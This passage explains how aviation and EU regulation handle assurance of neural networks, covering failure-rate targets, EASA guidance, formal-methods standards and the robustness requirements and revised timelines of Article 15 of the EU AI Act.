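Aviation has the most demanding numerical target. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour for large aircraft, and notes that evidence about a neural network is often just a test on held-out data. By the rule of three, showing such a rate through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or a century of flying for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

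The target applies to the failure of the aircraft's function, not to each component. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Testing each system to the 100,000-hour level takes 300,000 hours, which is expensive but possible. The hard part is then showing that the systems are independent.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component should work. Dario and colleagues report that EASA also recommends collecting training data that represent these conditions and monitoring for inputs outside the training distribution. For example, *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of runway images, labels each one by whether the aircraft is inside the intended approach cone or in a wider band around it, so developers can measure how performance changes at the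 boundary.

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal proofs in their 2023 report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*. Their example, a network that predicts the remaining life of a mechanical bearing, is far simpler than a camera system. They treat proofs as one possible source of evidence alongside testing. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is non-binding guidance.

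The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. It gives developers a common procedure, but they still have to choose a perturbation set that matters for their system.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats to address where appropriate, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It does not set a perturbation radius or a minimum certified accuracy, or require a formal proof. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

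As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply Article 15 directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The 2024 text did apply Article 15 directly to medical devices, so a network that reconstructs MRI scans might have to comply years before a network that finds runways faces an equivalent requirement.
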